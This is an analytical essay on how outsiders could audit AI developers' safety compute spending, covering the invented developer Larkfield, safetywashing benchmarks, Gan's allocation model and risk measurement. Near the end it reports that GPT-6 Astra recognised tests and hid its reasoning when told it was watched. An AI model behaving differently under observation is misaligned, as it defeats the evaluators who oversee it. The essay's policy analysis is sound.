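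Anthropic's plan is more promising in this respect, because the company wants its evaluators to monitor figures such as the share of compute that goes to safety. If they can examine the ledger and talk to the people who label the jobs, they could check Anthropic's 6% figure, which nobody outside the company has yet done. They could also monitor the share in weeks when Anthropic hadn't chosen to publish anything.

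Evaluators can only work with what they are allowed to see, so the terms of access matter as much as the amount of time they spend there. To check spending, they would need at least:

- the compute ledger and the invoices behind its totals
- the rules for labelling jobs, with a record of any changes
- requests for chips and staff from safety teams, including those that managers refused
- any internal plan for meeting a promise, with the date on which someone wrote it
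- the right to publish a short conclusion without the company's approval

The refused requests may be the most informative item, because a ledger lists only jobs that ran. A safety team that asked for 100 units of compute and got 20 looks the same in the ledger as one that asked for 20 and got all 20. The first team might have asked for too much, but evaluators could judge that by reading its proposals.

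Inside access has its own problems. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to like the people they are assessing, or hope to work there later. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, such as after an awkward report. A law like the one Amodei proposes would make that harder.

There may also be too few evaluators. *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion from September 2026, covered METR's "monopoly on trust". If nearly everyone relies on one organisation, a mistake or a conflict of interest there affects what the public believes about several companies. A company that objected to METR's terms would also have few respected alternatives, which could delay a review even if the company wanted one. Anthropic's plan to use several organisations would help, as long as each can see enough to reach its own conclusion.

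Checking spending requires less rare expertise than judging whether a model is dangerous, so there could be more auditors to choose from. An accounting firm could reconcile the ledger with the invoices, and a few AI researchers could review a sample of the safety jobs. If those researchers came from universities and were replaced every year, they would have less time to grow close to the company. Such a team would find Larkfield's mistake in perhaps a few days, once it had the ledger and permission to talk to the people who had labelled the jobs.

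## Does a small share show that a commitment is hollow?

Even if an auditor confirmed that Larkfield, the invented developer, used 6% of its research compute for safety, people would disagree about whether that was enough. A critic who calls Larkfield's commitments hollow assumes that keeping them takes more than 6%. If Larkfield had promised 20% of its research compute, the critic would be right. But most developers have promised careful tests or safe models, and nobody knows what share of compute those take.

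A small share is weak evidence that a commitment is hollow if sincere developers often have small shares too. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all developers mean their safety promises. Of the insincere ones, 95% use less than a tenth of their research compute for safety, but so do 70% of the sincere ones, because their researchers don't need more. Learning that a developer uses less than a tenth then raises the chance that it is insincere from 50% to only 58%. Now suppose that 60% of insincere developers and 20% of sincere ones refuse their safety teams' reasonable requests for chips. Learning of a refusal raises the chance from 50% to 75%. Critics and companies mostly disagree about how many sincere developers have small shares, which this example sets at 70%.

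### Why a small share may be enough

Some safety work needs people and time more than computing power. David Robinson, who led the team writing the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models, left and then wrote in The Atlantic that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wanted developers to have the layers of redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. Longer schedules and a second person to check the first one's work use hardly any computing power, so OpenAI could have doubled its safety researchers' compute without fixing what Robinson complained about.

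Safety work may also be spread across product teams, as Anthropic said when it objected to an outside count of its safety staff. A small share of a fast-growing total can also be a large and growing amount. In this example, Larkfield's research compute doubles every year while safety's share of it halves over three years, so the compute used for safety quadruples over that period.

| Year | Research compute | Safety share | Safety compute | Other research |
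|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | 6% | $240 million | $3.8 billion |
| 2 | $8 billion | 5% | $400 million | $7.6 billion |
| 3 | $16 billion | 4% | $640 million | $15.4 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | 3% | $960 million | $31.0 billion |

Larkfield could point out that it had quadrupled its safety compute, and a critic could reply that it had halved safety's share. Which matters more depends on the work. Finding a way to detect deception in models may cost about the same however much the company spends on capability, so the amount spent on safety matters more. But the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities grows with each new model, and the cost of monitoring grows with each additional agent, so for that work the share matters more.

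*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* generalizes this point using a model of identical competing developers. In the model, cheaper compute leads to more safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in spending on both raises safety relative to performance. Larkfield's $960 million is therefore reassuring only if safety research benefits from growth at least as much as capability research does.

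Companies can also reply that results matter more than inputs. Amodei argued in his November essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices, and that good choices can make those risks very small. If he is right, a small, well-directed effort could achieve more than a large, careless one. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz calls this view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what it is trying to build.

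### Why computing power still matters

The argument that safety needs people more than chips gets weaker as AI agents do more of the research, because agents run on chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. Such an AI could do most of the programming for both safety experiments and capability research, so a safety team with few chips would also be short of workers. In 2023, Leike planned to use AI in a similar way on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and he expected this to need a huge amount of compute.

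Developers also behave as if compute determines how fast they progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's statements in its prospectus that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic keeps chips for research that could have served paying customers, so it must value them more highly in research, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. If a company values research chips this highly but claims that its safety researchers can do without them, it needs a good explanation.

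A small share may not show that a commitment is hollow, since capability research could benefit more from compute than safety research does. The requests that OpenAI refused are therefore better evidence than the size of any share, because they came from the researchers who knew the work best.

Even a share that is too small may result from competitive pressure rather than insincerity. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though winning has a negative expected value for them. A developer in that position might be sincere about its safety commitments and still spend too little on them. Its sincerity would not make the public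 safer, but a rule that also slowed its rivals would probably help more than criticising its motives.

### Safetywashing

Companies' claim that safety is part of ordinary product work is the hardest to test, because much of what makes a model safe also makes it useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes a chapter on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, with sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified. Many engineers at an AI company could place their ordinary work under one of those headings.

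"Safetywashing" means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks researchers used to measure safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's 12 scores to a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

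They used Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose there are five, and the safety ranking matches the capability ranking except that the top two are swapped. Those two models are each one place off, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

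| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
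| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. TruthfulQA scores, for example, had an 83% correlation with training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better score for truthfulness and call it safety progress. If it counted everything that improved the score as safety work, it could include much of its ordinary training budget in its safety spending.

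Scores for resisting sycophancy and for lacking dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable. A developer can't improve these scores just by building a larger model, so progress on them is better evidence of safety work. But the dangerous-knowledge result is almost true by definition, because the benchmark, WMDP, gives lower scores to models that know more about a dangerous subject.

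A safety property with a high correlation can still be valuable. People are better off with a model that doesn't repeat medical myths, even if it improved only because it got larger. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to the general growth of models and work on those that growth won't solve. In one of their examples, the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. That makes it a bad way to compare different models, but researchers can still use it to compare two training methods on the same model. A developer that claims to have built safety into its products could run a similar test, training one model with and without the safety work and publishing the difference. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often moved away from controls like this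 once a benchmark became popular.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, and a benchmark's correlation can change as models improve. The method also compares finished models, so it can't show whether a particular team's project was about safety. Dean and Larsen's 2026 proposal is more practical. They admit that they can't define capability work precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute labelled as something else. Under their rule, most safety work in product teams would count as capability research.

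### Where the proposed minimum shares come from

A critic could avoid arguing about sincerity by naming a minimum share. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% of research compute isn't directly comparable, because a budget includes salaries and ethical use covers more than preventing catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues argued at length that safety research was neglected and urgent, which supports a large increase, but they did not calculate the figure of a third from an estimate of how much research the problems need.

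A proposal posted on a forum in November 2026 draws on the costs of nuclear plants to support a safety share of 25% by the time AI reaches a stated level of capability. The comparison gives a reason for the number, but it is loose. Engineers know how a reactor can fail and which parts of the plant prevent it, so they can price the containment building and the backup cooling. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a safe AI model. A nuclear plant's safety share also depends on whether the total is the cost of construction or the cost over the plant's lifetime, and AI developers' accounts have the same problem. At most, the comparison suggests that a society can spend a large share of a dangerous technology's cost on safety and still find the technology worth having.

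The AI Futures Project wants minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which models developers can use for research, and a ceiling on the risk in any month. It gives its reasons, including a worked example with probabilities of catastrophe under different policies. The probabilities are judgements, but readers can see where they disagree. The monthly ceiling limits risk directly instead of setting inputs such as compute shares, which would make it a better rule if anyone could measure the risk.

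In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that policymakers define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If developers passed that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal doesn't set a share for safety spending, and a small share might be acceptable until developers pass the threshold. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

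Economists have a more general method. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If a driver is willing to pay up to $400 for an airbag that lowers her chance of dying by 1 in 20,000, she should be willing to pay about $8,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Across a whole population, even small risks justify enormous spending, and the newsletter concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does. It draws on papers that the economist Chad Jones, who is on leave from Stanford, wrote before he moved to Anthropic.

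This is a good argument for spending more if the money would work. Crash records show how many lives airbags save, but nobody has comparable records for a billion dollars of safety research. The method also gives an amount for society as a whole to spend, so it doesn't determine what share of its compute a particular developer should devote to safety research.

### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra safety compute should come from. In his model, a developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months, the developer's total compute doubles every six months, and its AI progresses from an Automated Coder to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At any point, a catastrophe could occur in which people permanently lose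 control of AI.

The danger has two parts. Using a capable model is dangerous in every month that it continues, and training a more capable one is dangerous however slowly it happens. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from use + danger from progress) × e^(−knowledge)

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Learning that does need it has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by about 36%.

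The extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the developer to the danger from models in use for more months. Customers lose in this case too, because they get better models later. Gan compares the two options by how much each reduces danger per unit of service that customers lose, starting from a plan in which safety already gets 14.8% of compute.

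| Source of the extra compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it frees at the end | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of those chips | 0.111 |

When capability research finishes, its chips are free for other uses. If customers can use all of them right away, delaying the research harms customers a lot, so it is less harmful to take the extra safety compute from customers now than to take it from the research. If those chips can't serve customers, a delay does much less harm, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research.

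Gan then looks for the plans that reduce risk the most without taking away more than 11.5% of the service customers would otherwise get over the 18 months. The plans also can't delay any capability by more than 12 months.

| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
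| Customers pay, shares change in twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

If the twelve-stage plan can also cut capability research, the risk falls by less than one additional percentage point. Starting early works well because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all later danger. In this plan, the safety share falls back to 5%, the lowest that Gan allows, by the halfway point of the capability scale. A critic who saw only the second half would find the same small share as in a company that had never made the extra effort.

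In a second calibration, the full-speed risk is 25% and the best customer-funded plan lowers it to about 14%. This doesn't independently confirm the first result. Probability and total danger are connected by the formula

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

Total danger drops from 1.39 to 0.71 when risk falls from 75% to 51%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when risk falls from 25% to 14%. Total danger is cut by about 49% in both cases because they use the same model of how safety research works and differ only in starting risk.

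The most important assumption is the 0.086, which determines how productive safety research is. Gan chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's judgement that a stricter policy, which he interpreted as a 12-month pause at the start, could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. With this value, a year of safety research at a 5% share removes almost two-thirds of all later danger. Gan acknowledges that his reading of the judgement is a modelling choice that makes safety research productive. Someone who thinks alignment research has achieved little so far would choose a much lower number and get a much smaller benefit.

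He also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level, for example because an AI still under control then helps to align its successors. In a variation where the danger continues, the constant-share plan leaves a probability of catastrophe above 99%. And he assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so his model can't show whether critics are right to focus on shares.

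Gan's main results assume that safety research doesn't make models more capable. Ren and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because scores on many of the benchmarks that safety researchers used rose with capability. Gan also considers a regulator who must set the shares without knowing whether safety research raises capability. The risk could then be as much as 5.9 points higher than if the regulator knew and chose the best shares.

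Gan's conclusion about where the extra compute should come from also depends on his assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is the better source, however many chips customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he would take the extra compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%. He also models a single developer and represents its rivals only by the 12-month limit on delays.

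Gan says his results show what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply and don't estimate the real probability of catastrophe. The model is still useful in the dispute about shares because it shows what someone would need to know before calling 5% too little. Anyone who cites the 51% as evidence for a larger share would first have to defend the 0.086.

### Measuring tonnes and measuring risk

Critics also compare climate spending with AI spending, and that comparison has the same weakness. Suppose Larkfield has $20 million a year to spend on its climate target and uses a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The prices below are invented.

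| Purchase | Price | What $20 million buys | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from old wind farms | $2 per megawatt-hour | 10 TWh | 4 million tonnes less on paper, almost none in the air |
| Price support for new solar farms | $10 per megawatt-hour | 2 TWh | Up to 800,000 tonnes less |
| Carbon removal | $200 per tonne | 100,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes less |

A purchase's share of spending doesn't show how much it helps the climate. All three purchases are the same share of Larkfield's spending, but the new solar farms do up to eight times as much for the climate as the carbon removal, and the certificates do little except lower Larkfield's published emissions.

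Readers can, however, judge climate commitments by emissions instead of the share of spending. Google's emissions in 2025 were 81% above their 2019 level, so the company was far from net zero regardless of its spending. Even where the accounting method changes the total a lot, as it does for Meta, readers can see both figures and compare each with earlier years.

AI safety has no unit comparable to the tonne, partly because the worst outcomes would be rare and might happen only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe amounts to about 11% over a year. A developer posing that risk would have about an 89% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, and a developer ten times safer would have about a 99% chance. A year without a catastrophe would therefore give an outsider little reason to trust one more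 than the other.

Tests before release could replace some of the missing evidence, but they are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. More compute for testing would have helped only if the testers had known how to design a test that Astra didn't recognise.

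Counting incidents has a similar problem. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* simulates how much of AI systems' work might become uncooperative, and treats more than 10% as high risk. Observed misbehaviour often differs between the simulations that go well and those that go badly, but in many cases only slightly. A developer that looks harder for misbehaviour will also find more of it, so a rising count may even reflect better safety work.

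Expert grades such as the Future of Life Institute's combine many kinds of evidence, but if a company's grade rises from C to C+, nobody can calculate how much safer the public is or what each unit of risk reduction cost. Some narrower results can be counted, such as how often a fixed set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards. If a developer published that rate every quarter beside the compute it spent on lowering it, outsiders could judge whether the spending was effective. That rate would cover misuse by customers but not the danger that a model escapes human control, which is the main reason critics want developers to spend a larger share on safety.
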